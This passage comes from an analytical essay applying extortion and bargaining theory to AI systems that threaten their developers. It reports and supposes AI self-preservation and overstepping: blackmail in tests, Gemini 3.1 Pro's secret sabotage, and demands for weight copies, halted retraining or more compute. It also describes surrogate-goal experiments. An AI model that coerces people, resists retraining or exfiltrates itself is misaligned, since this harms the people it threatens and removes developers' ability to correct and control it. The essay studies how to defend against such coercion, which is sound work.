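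The number of victims matters too. If Alice's button took $1,000 from each of ten people, each might refuse in the hope that the others would pay. Baumann thinks having several victims could make extortion harder if they can organise to retaliate together. If they can't, Alice may be able to threaten them one at a time.

### The argument for refusing even once

By ordinary reasoning about consequences, the director should concede once the June letter has arrived, since 4 is less than 10. Under logical decision theory, a family of views about rational choice, the director should instead ask which policy is best for a victim to have, given that others may predict it. If the agent wrote because it expected the hospital to concede, then a hospital that was going to refuse would probably never have received the letter.

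The strength of this argument depends on how well the agent predicts. Suppose a victim loses 10 on average by refusing a threat and 4 by conceding, and the agent threatens only the victims it expects to concede. If its predictions are correct 90 percent of the time, a victim with a policy of refusing is threatened only when the agent makes a mistake, and loses 1 on average. A victim with a policy of conceding is threatened 90 percent of the time and loses 3.6 on average. Refusing leads to a smaller average loss as long as the agent is right more than about 71 percent of the time. At 60 percent, the average loss is 4 for refusing and only 2.4 for conceding.

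Baumann adds that the same reasoning could deter the extortionist. If an AI thinks that other AIs reason much as it does, its own decision to extort is evidence that they will extort it. An AI that expects to be a victim as often as an extortionist would then have a reason never to extort. This wouldn't deter an AI confident that it was the strongest system.

A director who finds all this too strange can get much of the benefit by making a commitment before any demand arrives, because the agent can then predict a refusal from the commitment. The difference is that logical decision theory recommends refusing even if the director never made one. (Some of its supporters would have the victim concede with a set probability, low enough to keep threats unprofitable.)

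But people can't easily show what their policy is. Every victim wants to look like someone who refuses, so Baumann argues that a rational threatener should believe a signal only to the extent that it would be hard to fake. Governments have the same problem. Lapan and Sandler's *To Bargain or Not To Bargain* (1988) examined when a government would want to commit to never negotiating with terrorists. According to *Terrorism and game theory* (2003), it showed that the policy works only if terrorists believe it, and that a government may regret its pledge when the hostage is important enough. An AI that can predict which victims will secretly give in would make this problem worse, since it could ignore what they announce and target those victims.

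The extortionist can also adopt a policy of always carrying out its threats, so that victims who predict this will give in. Baumann finds no obvious winner even between two agents that can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. Kreps and Wilson find a similar impasse when each side is unsure whether the other will ever back down. Both may keep fighting at a loss, each hoping that the other will give up first.

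Baumann mentions that people may have an advantage if an AI can predict them well but they can't predict it. Because the AI can see their commitments and they can't see the AI's, they can commit first and leave it to adapt. That would favour the hospital, provided its commitment is real and the AI hasn't already made one.

Some coercers make threats whether or not they expect the victim to concede, such as kidnappers who want publicity or martyrdom and models that blackmail because the scene reads like a thriller. Suppose a victim loses 4 by conceding to a threat and 10 by refusing. Suppose also that most coercers predict perfectly and threaten only victims who will concede, while the rest threaten everyone. A victim who always concedes then loses 4, and a victim who always refuses loses an average of 10 times the share of coercers who threaten everyone. Always refusing loses less only if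 that share is below 40 percent.

To find out whether a particular model belongs in that group, researchers could rerun the blackmail tests with one more email in the inbox showing that Kyle had refused to give in to a blackmailer before, and see whether the model still threatened him.

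## What changes when the coercer does not need money or compete for victims?

A ransomware gang wants money, which many victims have, so if it learns that one hospital won't pay, it can attack another. Other gangs compete for the same victims. If an AI wants to stay in operation, its developer may be the only one who can keep it running.

### Ransom as a business

In Good Authority's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (2016), the political economist Anja Shortland explains how insurers at Lloyd's of London keep ransoms low. About 20 firms there write or reinsure all kidnapping insurance. When someone kidnaps a client's employee, the insurer provides an experienced consultant, who checks that the hostage is alive and then takes time to bargain hard. A quick and generous payment would be easier for the family and the employer, but later victims would bear most of the cost, because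 other kidnappers would hear of it. Lloyd's can expel a firm that takes such shortcuts. Most kidnappings end with a ransom of thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, and about 98 percent of insured victims of criminal kidnappings come home safely.

These insurers pay but limit the ransom, which in the simple model can deter kidnappers as much as refusing to pay would. The invented kidnapper who gains 100 from a ransom breaks even when 43 percent of families pay. If the going ransom falls to 50, he needs 82 percent of them to pay, and at 40 he needs all of them. Real insurers aim only to keep ransoms high enough to bring the hostage home and too low to attract new kidnappers, so kidnapping continues at a fairly predictable rate.

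Shortland's main example of runaway ransoms is Somali piracy. In an interview with King's College London, she said that pirate attacks were rare as long as the owners of hijacked ships were poor or well informed. Then a few impatient owners and inexperienced governments paid premium ransoms, and attacks multiplied until expensive naval and private security made piracy unprofitable. In *Ronald Coase and Hijack for Ransom*, she argues that such payments raise later ransoms and attract new kidnappers. The timing of the piracy boom is consistent with her argument, but one episode can't show how much of the boom the ransoms caused.

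Insurers have had less success with ransomware. According to King's College London's *From Somali Pirates to Ransomware* (2026), insurers paid the first, small ransoms without question, and the demands kept growing. A gang inside a company's network could read the company's accounts and work out how much it could afford.

Criminals also have to collect the money. The police, a thief or a rival gang may intercept a cash ransom, and a gang paid in cryptocurrency usually wants to exchange it for ordinary money eventually. Each step gives someone a chance to catch the gang or stop the payment.

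### Where refusal sends extortion

When Argentina's government refused to deal with guerrillas, the guerrillas began kidnapping company executives instead. Jenkins suggests that refusal may have had "a diversionary instead of a deterrent effect". Foreign companies then withdrew their expatriate staff, but the guerrillas went on kidnapping local employees, for whom the companies were equally obliged to negotiate.

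Diversion helps only the victim who refuses. If one hospital announces that it will never pay and the gang attacks another hospital instead, the first hospital will appear to have deterred the gang, but the number of attacks will be the same.

A single AI that needs something only its developer can provide cannot choose among victims. In one respect, this makes refusal more powerful. A developer that is the only possible target can lower the overall concession rate from 100 percent to zero by itself, without diverting the threat to anyone else, whereas one country that stops paying ransoms barely lowers the rate.

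But an AI with one possible target also gives up very little by trying again. A gang that spends a month on a hospital that won't pay loses income it could have earned from other victims, which is part of k, the cost of making the threat. The AI has no other victims, so its k and break-even rate are lower. It may also change its method instead of its victim, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did when it turned to secret sabotage.

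A developer also contains several possible targets, including executives, engineers and contractors, as well as staff at any company it rents computers from. An AI that wants to be copied to an outside server needs only one person with the right access. If the chief executive refuses, it can threaten a junior engineer, much as the guerrillas moved on to local employees. The concession rate that matters is therefore that of the person the AI thinks is most likely to give in. A policy that binds only the chief executive may not change that rate.

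### What an AI might demand

A demand for money is easier for a victim to negotiate, because the victim can offer less, pay late or prove that it has no more. Shortland told King's College London that a government negotiating over a hostage instead faces a "whole wish list", including prisoner releases and policy changes, and can't easily show that it is short of money.

An AI's demands could be different again. It might ask for computing power, access to other systems, or a copy of its weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and a computer needs to run it. It might also ask its developer to leave it running or to stop retraining it.

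| Demand | How it could help the AI make its next demand | Can people take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Pays for computing or for people's help | Sometimes, if they can trace and freeze it |
| Continued operation | Gives the AI more time to act | Yes, while they control the computers |
| Computing power | Lets it work faster or run more copies | Yes, if they can still switch the machines off |
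| Access to email or other systems | Reveals secrets and new ways to do harm | Partly, since the AI may keep what it learned |
| A copy of its weights on outside computers | Weakens the developer's power to shut it down | Probably not |
| A halt to retraining | Preserves the goals that led to the demand | Yes, unless the AI uses the delay to prevent it |

The insurers' method of paying little and slowly might still work for some of an AI's demands. If the AI demands to be kept running, a developer could offer another week instead of another year, and use the week to investigate. But if it demands a copy of its weights, half a copy is useless to it, and there is no market price for a full copy to guide the negotiation.

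### Concessions that shift power

A developer that hands a coercive AI control of its computers is weaker in every later dispute with that AI. A hospital that pays a ransomware gang may be no weaker than before, since it can repair its defences before the next demand. Ransom money does strengthen extortionists, and Jenkins suggests thinking of a ransom as the number of AK-47s it would buy.

Governments have long faced this problem with territory. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states that divide territory between them. In each period, one state demands a new division and the other either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes all the territory, but both sides suffer losses from fighting. Each side's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous period, so a state that gives up land bargains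 from a weaker position in the next one.

The same logic applies to an AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer values control of its systems at 100 and would have a 90 percent chance of winning an open confrontation, in which it would lose 10 whatever the outcome. Confrontation is therefore worth 80 to the developer. The AI demands a copy of its weights on outside computers, which would cut the developer's chance of winning to 50 percent. Confrontation would then be worth only 40, and the AI could demand anything that left the developer slightly better off than that. Even if the copy did no harm in itself, the developer could eventually lose 40 by handing it over.

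If the AI demanded money and couldn't use it to improve its chances, the developer could always choose a confrontation worth 80. The AI might promise to ask for nothing more after getting the copy. Both sides could be better off if it kept that promise, since a confrontation would hurt them both. But once it had the copy, it would have good reason to ask again, and the developer would be in a worse position to object.

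Conceding can still be the developer's better choice. Suppose the AI asks for a little more computing power, which lowers the developer's chance of winning from 90 to 89 percent. Confrontation will then be worth 79 next month instead of 80 now. If a month of peace is worth more than the computing power plus that lost point, the developer does better to concede. The same may be true next month, and the month after. Fearon finds that such gradual concessions, which Schelling called salami tactics, can be the best policy available to the side that concedes. In his model, war never breaks out if the demands can be as small as the stronger bargainer likes and the chance of winning changes smoothly.

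How far the concessions go depends on how much each gain improves a state's odds of winning a war. If extra territory makes little difference, the two states settle into a rough balance from almost any starting point. If it makes a large difference, the state that starts out weaker loses everything, or nearly everything. An AI that starts far behind its developer could gain ground in the first case until the two were roughly equal, but in the second the developer could keep pressing its advantage.

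The smooth version of the model fits a demand for the weights poorly. Fearon also considers two states separated by a river or a mountain range, where a foothold on the far side brings a sudden military advantage. The threatened state may then prefer to fight rather than allow the crossing, because no smaller concession is available and the other side can't commit to stopping there. A copy of the weights outside the developer's control looks like such a foothold. So the model gives the developer a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on deterring other AIs and holds even if nobody else learns of the refusal.

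Refusing may lead to a confrontation. An AI with a one-in-ten chance of winning would normally back down, but one that expects to be erased soon might try anyway.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies a bargaining model of war to AIs that are roughly as powerful as humans and have conflicting goals. He argues that as these AIs got more data and computing power, they could grow stronger quickly, sometimes in jumps, even if people conceded nothing. A bargain that suited both sides in January might not suit a much stronger AI in June. If he is right, refusing concessions preserves the developer's position only for a while. He proposes, among other things, capping increases in AI capabilities, which would directly limit the shift in power.

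### When carrying out the harm pays

So far the coercer has lost something, or at least gained nothing, by carrying out its threat. Suppose instead that the agent threatening the hospital has found a buyer for the patient records. It would gain 100 from a concession and 5 from selling the records after a refusal. Breaking in cost it 1, and nobody can punish it. In the model, the cost of carrying out the threat is now negative, with c = −5:

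q* = (−5 + 0 + 1) / (100 − 5) ≈ −0.04

No concession rate is low enough to deter the agent. Even if every hospital refuses, it still makes 4 from each attempt. Paying may not stop the sale either.

Refusal can still deter an agent with a negative c. If breaking in cost 10 instead of 1, the break-even rate would be about 5 percent. The agent would still sell the records after a refusal, because it would already have spent the 10, but it wouldn't break in if it expected nearly every hospital to refuse. Better security could therefore make a no-concessions policy work against this agent. Refusal may also discourage other coercers who gain less from the harm or spend more on the break-in.

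Carrying out a threat could even give an AI some of what it demanded. Suppose it demands that its developer halt retraining, and threatens to wipe the computers that would do the retraining. If the developer refuses, wiping them delays the retraining anyway. The AI that threatened to expose Kyle's affair would have gained no such benefit from exposing it. Good backups on separate machines might protect the developer more than any announcement about concessions, because they would reduce what the AI could gain by carrying out the threat.

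Terrorists often gain something from a kidnapping even when it wins no concessions. The groups that held Americans in Lebanon in the 1980s wanted comrades freed from prison in Kuwait and, by Jenkins's account, never won that demand. But holding hostages made the groups important in Lebanon's civil war and protected them from American retaliation. The groups gained these benefits as soon as they took the hostages, so the benefits lower k in the model, as publicity does.

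Other benefits come from carrying out the threat, which makes c negative. Jenkins notes that the Islamic State killed hostages partly to show its conviction and attract recruits, and that a group holding several nationalities may kill some captives to pressure the others' governments. Some terrorists make demands they know a government will reject so that they can kill the hostage and blame the government.

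Killing a hostage can get a kidnapper a larger ransom or put him out of business, depending partly on how other people respond. Shortland told King's College London that some governments react to a hostage's death by raising their offers for the rest, when they should penalize it. Among criminal kidnappers, killing has the opposite effect. One of them, quoted by Good Authority, explained that nobody will negotiate with a kidnapper known for killing his victims.

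This gives an AI's victims some influence over c if the AI's benefit depends on how they respond. A developer that responds to one leak by granting the next demand makes leaking worthwhile for the AI. But if the AI sells what it stole or destroys the machines that were going to retrain it, it benefits no matter how anyone responds.

### Would an AI need money after all?

An AI outside its developer's control would still need computers to run on, and it would have to steal them, persuade somebody to lend them, or pay for them. If it pays, it has some of the same weaknesses as a gang.

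*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research group IC3, explains where these weaknesses lie. Payment systems for AI agents overwhelmingly use stablecoins, digital tokens that hold a steady value against the dollar. The main issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze tokens and do so when governments ask them to enforce sanctions. Financial regulation also applies mainly where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, which an extortionist who wants to buy a house must eventually do.

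An AI might never exchange its cryptocurrency for ordinary money. It could hold the cryptocurrency itself and pay other agents with it directly, and Allen and colleagues point out that it would then be unclear whom regulators should pursue. Freezing a stablecoin requires somebody to connect the account with the extortion, and other cryptocurrencies have no issuer that can freeze them. Nobody can simply reverse a completed payment on a public blockchain.

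Money alone doesn't keep an agent running, though. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company hosting an agent on a single machine can shut it down however much money it has. An AI's need for computing therefore gives people something to withhold even when they can't stop its payments. Having that option doesn't restore the full effect of refusing a ransom, because the agent may have honest earnings or stolen money, and a hospital's refusal cuts off neither.

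Economic dependence could also limit how much harm an AI wants to do. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) considers an AI that gives no weight to human welfare but wants resources that people produce, such as zinc for making paperclips. If people can punish theft, and are better off punishing it than tolerating it, the AI will buy the zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move some of their production to a rival that takes less, so each AI has a reason to leave them something.

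Even an AI with no rivals may choose not to take everything people produce. Suppose taking everything would give it 100 this year but only 10 in every later year, because people would no longer have much reason to produce, while taking a share would give it 40 every year. Under Thompson's formula, the AI should take the share if it values next year's income at least two-thirds as much as this year's. Thompson compares such an AI to a rational autocrat who taxes his subjects instead of ruining them. If the AI has only one chance to take anything, people can still decline to produce a surplus until it pays in advance.

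Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't impose sanctions, they have nowhere else to go, and the AI cares little about the future. This usefully corrects the idea that a powerful AI with the wrong goals must destroy everyone. In the simple model, it gives a reason to expect that carrying out a very destructive threat would often harm the AI itself. For example, an AI that depends on its developer's engineers and data centres would lose something by wrecking them.

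But his results mainly concern how much the AI takes, and they are less reassuring about whether people can refuse. The autocrat in his model collects its tax every year, and people have no effective way to resist. A hospital that hands over a bearable share of its computers each year survives but is still being extorted.

The argument also assumes that the AI is patient. Thompson expects a digital AI to be patient because it can make backups and has no natural lifespan. That may be true of an AI secure enough to plan for centuries. But an AI that expects its developer to replace it within days has only that long to benefit from restraint, unless it cares about something that will outlast it.

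Finally, the AI has to want what people produce. Thompson thinks it might, even if it could do every job better itself, because its computing power would have more valuable uses. This is the usual economic argument for hiring someone to do work you could do faster, and it holds as long as the worker costs less than the work is worth. But people could not rely on it for protection if they used land and electricity that the AI could put to better use. Thompson allows that a self-sufficient AI might harm people as a side effect of other projects, and suggests that they could pay it to stop, though they could do this only if they had something it wanted.

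## Should a refusal hold against a threat of irreversible harm?

A no-concessions policy means accepting some losses now to prevent more later, so it makes sense only if someone will be able to benefit later. When a government refuses to pay for a hostage and the hostage dies, the government can still refuse the next kidnapper. If an AI meets a refusal by carrying out a threat to release a deadly virus or wreck a country's power grid for years, there may be nobody in a position to benefit from having refused.

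### The victim's test

A victim should concede if the threatened harm, multiplied by how much refusing raises its probability, is greater than the combined loss from this demand and the later demands that conceding invites.

Suppose that refusing an AI's demand would raise the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, and that the catastrophe would do 1,000,000 units of harm. Refusing would then add 10,000 units of expected harm. If meeting the demand would do 400 units of harm and lead to later demands that do another 100, conceding would do 500 in total, so the victim should concede.

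Suppose instead that conceding would bring two more such threats, each with a 1 percent risk of the same catastrophe. The later cost is then 20,000, and the victim should refuse. This assumes that the risk remains however the victim answers the later threats. If the victim could remove it each time for another 400, two more threats would cost only 800. But the risk could easily remain, because the AI might misread the answer, or whoever is in charge next time might refuse.

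A big enough threat doesn't automatically justify giving in. As the threatened harm grows, what the victim would give up by conceding matters less and less, until the victim is effectively comparing the chance of catastrophe after refusing with the chance of catastrophe, now or later, after conceding. In the second example, the chance is 1 percent after refusing and about 2 percent after conceding, and making the catastrophe ten times worse wouldn't change which is larger.

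So whether the developer should refuse depends heavily on what the AI demands. Letting it run for another week on computers the developer can still switch off may add very little to the later risk. Letting it copy its weights to outside computers could add so much that the developer has to refuse, even if refusing carries a 1 percent risk of irreversible harm. Both risks are hard to estimate, and a frightened developer will probably think harder about the immediate one than the later one.

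### Why governments abandon their pledges

Governments that promise never to concede tend to change their minds when the loss is large enough. *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) describes a model of this that Lapan and Sandler built in 1988. The government first decides how much to spend on making hostage-taking difficult. The terrorists then estimate their chances of seizing hostages and of winning concessions, and attack if they expect to gain. There may be no attack, a failed attack, or a successful one that ends with or without concessions.

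A government pledges to refuse terrorists' demands before it knows whom they will take hostage, so it can't know how bad the consequences of keeping the pledge will be. If they take someone important enough, refusing will be worse than giving in. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent, meaning that the best policy to announce beforehand is no longer the best one to follow when the time comes. Israel also had a policy of refusal, but in May 1974 it was prepared to trade prisoners for schoolchildren whom terrorists had seized at Maalot.

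In Lapan and Sandler's model, a pledge to refuse terrorists' demands is not enough, even if the terrorists believe it. The government must also know in advance how much it will lose by refusing, the terrorists must be able to gain only through concessions, and the government must spend enough on security to prevent any hostage-taking. The last condition makes the policy almost unnecessary, because without hostages there are no demands to refuse. Sandler and Arce's later survey, *Terrorism* (2007), identifies at least five unstated assumptions behind the policy and concludes that they seldom hold in practice.

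A pledge to refuse demands can deter some people even if it is sometimes broken under pressure. Suppose a government gives in only for the one hostage in ten it can't bear to lose. A kidnapper who takes people at random expects a 10 percent chance of success, well below the hypothetical kidnapper's break-even rate of 43 percent, so he is deterred. But a kidnapper who can choose his victim will take someone the government will give in for, such as a minister's daughter, and expect to succeed every time.

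An AI that can choose what to threaten is in the same position as the second kidnapper. If the hospital will refuse over stolen records but give in over its patients' ventilators, the AI would do better to threaten the ventilators. An unspoken exception for catastrophes therefore discourages small threats but encourages large ones. If the hospital announced the exception, the AI would know exactly how much harm to threaten, and if the hospital denied having one, it might not be believed.

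Sandler and Arce say that governments would have to limit their own discretion, perhaps through a constitutional amendment or a severe punishment for breaking the pledge. In the earlier example, the hospital loses 4 by conceding and 10 by refusing, so the director could be held to the policy by a personal penalty that he counts as a loss of more than 6. This is much harder when the stakes are catastrophic. An official who believed that a million lives were at risk would probably give in and accept prison. A law that did bind him would also bind him in the cases where he should concede under the victim's test.

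### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear blackmail is the closest people have come to threats that could leave no later round. In a 1959 lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (reprinted by the RAND Corporation as Ellsberg 1968), the strategist Daniel Ellsberg described it as a simple game in which the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the answer or punish. Like Schelling, Ellsberg thought the threatener's main difficulty is making a threat plausible when carrying it out would harm the threatener too. The remedies he described included making the victim unsure what would be rational, and seeming irrational, which he thought Hitler had managed by really being irrational.

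How plausible the threat has to be depends on what the victim stands to lose. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, used the term "critical risk" for the probability at which a decision changes, when he asked how sure the Soviet Union would have to be of an American nuclear attack before it preferred to strike first. The same idea applies to the victim's test. If the victim loses 500 by conceding and would lose 1,000,000 in the catastrophe, the critical risk is 500/1,000,000, or one in 2,000. The victim should concede if refusing raises the chance of catastrophe by more than that.

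Ellsberg wanted the critical risk to be high, because warning systems regularly produce ambiguous signs of an attack and he didn't want them to start a war. He proposed raising it by making American weapons harder to destroy, for example by moving them to submarines. A victim who gives in at a risk of one in 2,000 will also be acting on ambiguous signs, which is a reason to make hospitals and power grids better able to survive an attack.

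States have often resisted nuclear threats. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) found that attempts to compel another state with nuclear weapons succeeded about 30 percent of the time. One likely reason is that carrying out the threat can be ruinous for the threatener. Suppose a state would gain 100 from a concession and lose 10,000 in a nuclear war. If it is certain to carry out its threat after a refusal, the threat is worth making only if the chance of a concession is above 10,000/10,100, or about 99 percent, and hardly any threat is that likely to succeed.

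Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, described a way around this, "the threat that leaves something to chance". The state takes steps that might start a war by accident, rather than promising to start one. If each side would lose 10,000 in a war and the risk of war is 1 percent, each faces an expected loss of 100 after a refusal. The state's break-even rate falls to 50 percent, and the other side may well give up something worth less than 100. According to McDermott, such threats help to explain how nuclear powers keep competing when neither could win a nuclear war.

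The risk could come from an accident, a third party, faulty decision-making or, in a phrase of Schelling's that Arms Control Wonk (2017) quotes, "processes that we do not entirely understand". The phrase fairly describes a trained AI model. An AI could truthfully tell its victims that nobody can be sure how it will react to a refusal.

But many coercive AIs wouldn't need to leave anything to chance. *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists, among the conditions that favour extortion, a threat that hurts the victim much more than the threatener. Two nuclear powers are far from meeting that condition, because each can destroy the other. An AI that expects to be deleted soon may have nothing more to lose in a catastrophe, so it can threaten certain catastrophe rather than a risk of one. It would lack the fear of retaliation that probably kept nuclear powers cautious. The defence website War on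 the Rocks warns that even among states, the caution of the Cold War may turn out to belong to the past.

Downes and Glaser's explanation of their mixed results isn't very comforting either. When states can choose to stay out of a crisis, the ones that enter tend to be evenly matched, so the outcome depends on how each side signals its resolve. When a state can't stay out, a large advantage in the damage the other side can do should help the coercer. A hospital doesn't choose to enter a crisis with an AI, and it can do the AI very little damage in return. (The 30 percent figure also can't show how well refusal deters, because it leaves out the threats that states decided not to make.)

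War on the Rocks also separates nuclear blackmail from blackmail in a nuclear context. An AI that already ran a country's power grid might ask for more computing power without making a threat, and officials would still think about the grid before they answered. A policy that forbids concessions to threats gives them no clear guidance in that case.

### Bluffing with enormous threats

If victims give in to vast threats on slight evidence, bluffers have a reason to invent such threats. With a critical risk of one in 2,000, a bluffer with no virus or access to the grid can succeed with a letter that leaves the victim no more than 99.95 percent sure the threat is empty. If the letter fails, the bluffer can write another that threatens a thousand times as much harm, which lowers the critical risk to one in two million.

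Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging. Part of the answer is that larger threats should be harder to believe. If a victim finds a threat a thousand times less likely whenever it is a thousand times larger, a bluffer gains nothing by exaggerating. But people don't reliably reason like this, and for some threats they shouldn't. An AI that can shut down one power station through a flaw in the station's software may be able to shut down 50 others that use the same software.

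The victim's test already allows for bluffing in principle, because the later demands that a concession invites include bluffs. In the first example, conceding to a demand for 400 avoids an average loss of 10,000. If word of the concession brought more than 24 further letters, each costing another 400, the victim would have done better to refuse.

Bluffing could even cancel the whole benefit of giving in. Suppose that a genuine coercer carries out its threat half the time after a refusal and never after a concession, that the harm is again 1,000,000, and that each concession costs 500. If one letter in 100 is genuine, refusing leads to an average loss of 5,000 per letter, so victims do better to concede, even though most letters are bluffs. But concessions attract more bluffers, and letters take almost no effort to write. Once only one letter in 1,000 is genuine, the average loss from refusing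 falls to 500, the same as from conceding, and giving in no longer has any net benefit.

The obvious defence against a bluff is to ask for proof, which a no-concessions policy allows because it permits talking. A bluffer can't provide proof, and a genuine coercer may have to reveal how it would carry out the threat. If an AI shuts down one substation for an hour to show that it can, engineers may find the flaw it used and repair it everywhere else.

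Sandler and Arce describe another model by Lapan and Sandler, from 1993, in which terrorists know their own strength and the government has to judge it from their attacks. The government does better by giving in to groups whose early attacks exceed a certain level than by never giving in. It sometimes makes mistakes, because a weak group can look strong by spending most of its resources early, though it will have little left if the government isn't convinced. This is an argument against blanket refusal, but a government known to follow such a rule gives every coercer a reason to begin with a large attack.

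Proof that a threatener can cause harm is also weak evidence that it will. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* points out that nations sometimes bluff, and sometimes make a threat sincerely but change their minds when the time comes. Hostage negotiators can often discover a bluff by letting a deadline pass, but when the threatened harm is irreversible, that test could destroy whoever runs it. Perkovich (2026), who studies how the targets of nuclear threats should judge them, doubts that any method will give certain results and warns against both underestimating and overestimating threats. Those targets know roughly which states have nuclear weapons and how those states have behaved in the past, whereas people judging an AI's threats will have even less to go on.

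### Conceding by lottery

If always refusing risks catastrophe and always conceding invites more threats, a victim could decide by lottery. Some supporters of logical decision theory recommend this, and their reasoning is easiest to follow in the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide $10, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Suppose a fair split is $5 each, but the proposer offers only $4 and keeps $6. The other player accepts with a probability slightly below five-sixths. The proposer then gets slightly less than $5 on average and would have done better by offering $5, but the other player still usually gets the $4.

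Against a threat, the victim concedes with a probability just below q*, the break-even concession rate. The coercer loses a little on average, so a coercer that knows the odds shouldn't make the threat. If it makes the threat anyway, the victim has some chance of avoiding the harm. How much this helps depends on the coercer's costs:

| Coercer (all numbers invented) | q* | Threats in 100 to which the victim can concede |
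|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power that would lose 10,000 in a war | 0.99 | 98 |
| Kidnapper | 0.43 | 42 |
| Coercer with almost no costs | 0.01 | Fewer than 1 |
| AI with a buyer for the stolen records | −0.04 | None |

The lottery works very well against a nuclear power that is bound to carry out its threat, because the victim can give in nearly every time and the threat is still not worth making. It spares many victims at a q* of 0.43, but at 0.01 it spares almost none and is hardly different from always refusing. A coercive AI that can make threats with little effort and has nothing to lose belongs near the bottom of the table. A middle course would be most useful against such an AI, but this is where the lottery helps least.

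The lottery also requires more knowledge than a victim is likely to have. To set the odds, the director has to know what the AI would gain, what it would give up to make the threat and what punishment it expects. If he guesses that q* is 0.43 when it is really 0.2, his lottery makes extortion worthwhile for the AI. Without good information, he would have to choose very low odds of conceding or refuse outright. And if half the hospitals always concede and the AI can't tell which, no lottery can bring the average concession rate below 43 percent.

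The coercer has to know the odds and believe them. Schelling (1959) explains in *Randomization of threats and promises* that players in games of pure conflict randomize to keep their opponents from guessing what they will do. Here the victim instead has to publish the odds in advance and use a draw that outsiders can trust. The draw must also happen only once, because a kidnapper who already holds a hostage can easily ask again the next morning, and a second draw would raise his chance of a ransom from 42 to 66 percent.

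Finally, the lottery doesn't remove the temptation that Lapan and Sandler described. When the result is to refuse, the director still faces an expected loss of 10,000 that he could avoid for 500. He might hand the draw and the decision to an outside body, but that body would have to be willing to let the catastrophe happen.

### Giving the coercer something harmless to threaten

When an AI agent bargains on a person's behalf, a surrogate goal is meant to make a threat harmless even if the coercer carries it out. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* gives the example of Alice, who wants Bob to leave a local market and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Bob tells his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance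 of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out that threat, Bob loses nothing.

For the hospital, the substitute might be a threat by the coercer to waste some of its own computing power. The hospital's agent would give in to that threat exactly as often as to an equally costly threat against the ventilators. If it refused, the coercer would waste the computing power and the patients would be safe.

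A surrogate goal gives the coercer something harmless to threaten instead. Unlike a rule of never giving in, it takes nothing away from the coercer, who therefore has no reason to resist it. It also doesn't require anyone to decide who ought to win the dispute. But the coercer must believe that the agent really cares about the surrogate goal, and if the agent treats both threats the same, the coercer has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Researchers have suggested making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the real threat, although that could backfire with a coercer that hasn't noticed the surrogate goal.

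They tested whether language models could adopt such a goal, using 101 scenarios that GPT-4 drafted and they corrected. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens instead to burn the money that spreading the rumours would have cost. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each threat and compared how often the model gave in.

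They tried four methods. The simplest was a written instruction that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. Another was fine-tuning, which used further training on examples to teach the model to answer the surrogate threat as it had answered the ordinary one. In the three-step method, the model decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and answered the rewritten version in a fresh conversation, because a model that remembered the threat was harmless might be less willing to give in. The last method added special training for the rewriting step.

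Fine-tuning came closest to matching the responses to ordinary threats, with the three-step method a close second. The simple instruction did much worse. The researchers also checked for side effects with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, since an agent shouldn't object when, for example, artists burn banknotes.

| Method | Approximate change in behaviour when there was no threat |
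|---|---|
| Three steps | At most 1 to 5%, depending on the model |
| Simple instruction, with written reasoning | A bit over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | About 9% |
| Simple instruction, without written reasoning | Over 10% |

The simple instruction also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard ability tests, apparently because it refused more questions, while GPT-4 was unaffected. The researchers preferred the three-step method overall, but with GPT-3.5 it produced usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios, because the model refused to rewrite so many of the threats.

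These models are several generations old, and newer ones would probably follow the instruction better. A more serious limitation is that the models could only give in or refuse. A real agent might call the police, make a counter-offer or warn other victims, and it isn't always clear what the equivalent response to a surrogate threat would be. Some models also tended never to give in, so the researchers had to write instructions that made their answers more varied. The experiments covered only the side receiving the threat, so they didn't test whether a threatening AI would choose to burn money when it could do real damage.

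A coercive AI may often reject a substitute for its real threat. An AI that gains from carrying out the real threat, such as one with a buyer for the patient records, won't want a substitute that costs it money.

The substitute might also attract new coercers. The researchers matched the cost of carrying out the two threats, but threatening to burn your own money doesn't require breaking into a hospital and is unlikely to bring the police after you. If the invented kidnapper didn't have to plan an operation or fear arrest, his only cost would be the 5 for carrying out the threat, and his break-even rate would fall from 43 percent to about 5 percent. The agent could respond only to coercers who had shown that they could carry out the real threat, but then it would be asking for demonstrations again.

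A surrogate goal also protects the hospital only while its agent makes the decisions. An AI threatening the ventilators can instead write to the director, who still cares more about the patients than about the AI's computing bill.

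## Can people refuse an AI's threats and still trade with it?

Under a no-concessions policy, people can still buy things from an AI or pay it for its work. Some researchers think people should make such trades even with AIs whose goals they dislike. They argue that an AI has no reason to deal honestly if it gains nothing by doing so.

### Hiding or fighting

Suppose a model picks up a goal in training that its developer didn't intend. If the developer finds out, it will retrain or delete the model. The model can hide the goal and wait, or try to escape the developer's control, but it gains nothing by admitting the goal. The law professor Peter Salib said in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one." Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved a little like this when it secretly sabotaged an experiment because it expected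 the team to undo the cancellation if it cancelled the experiment openly.

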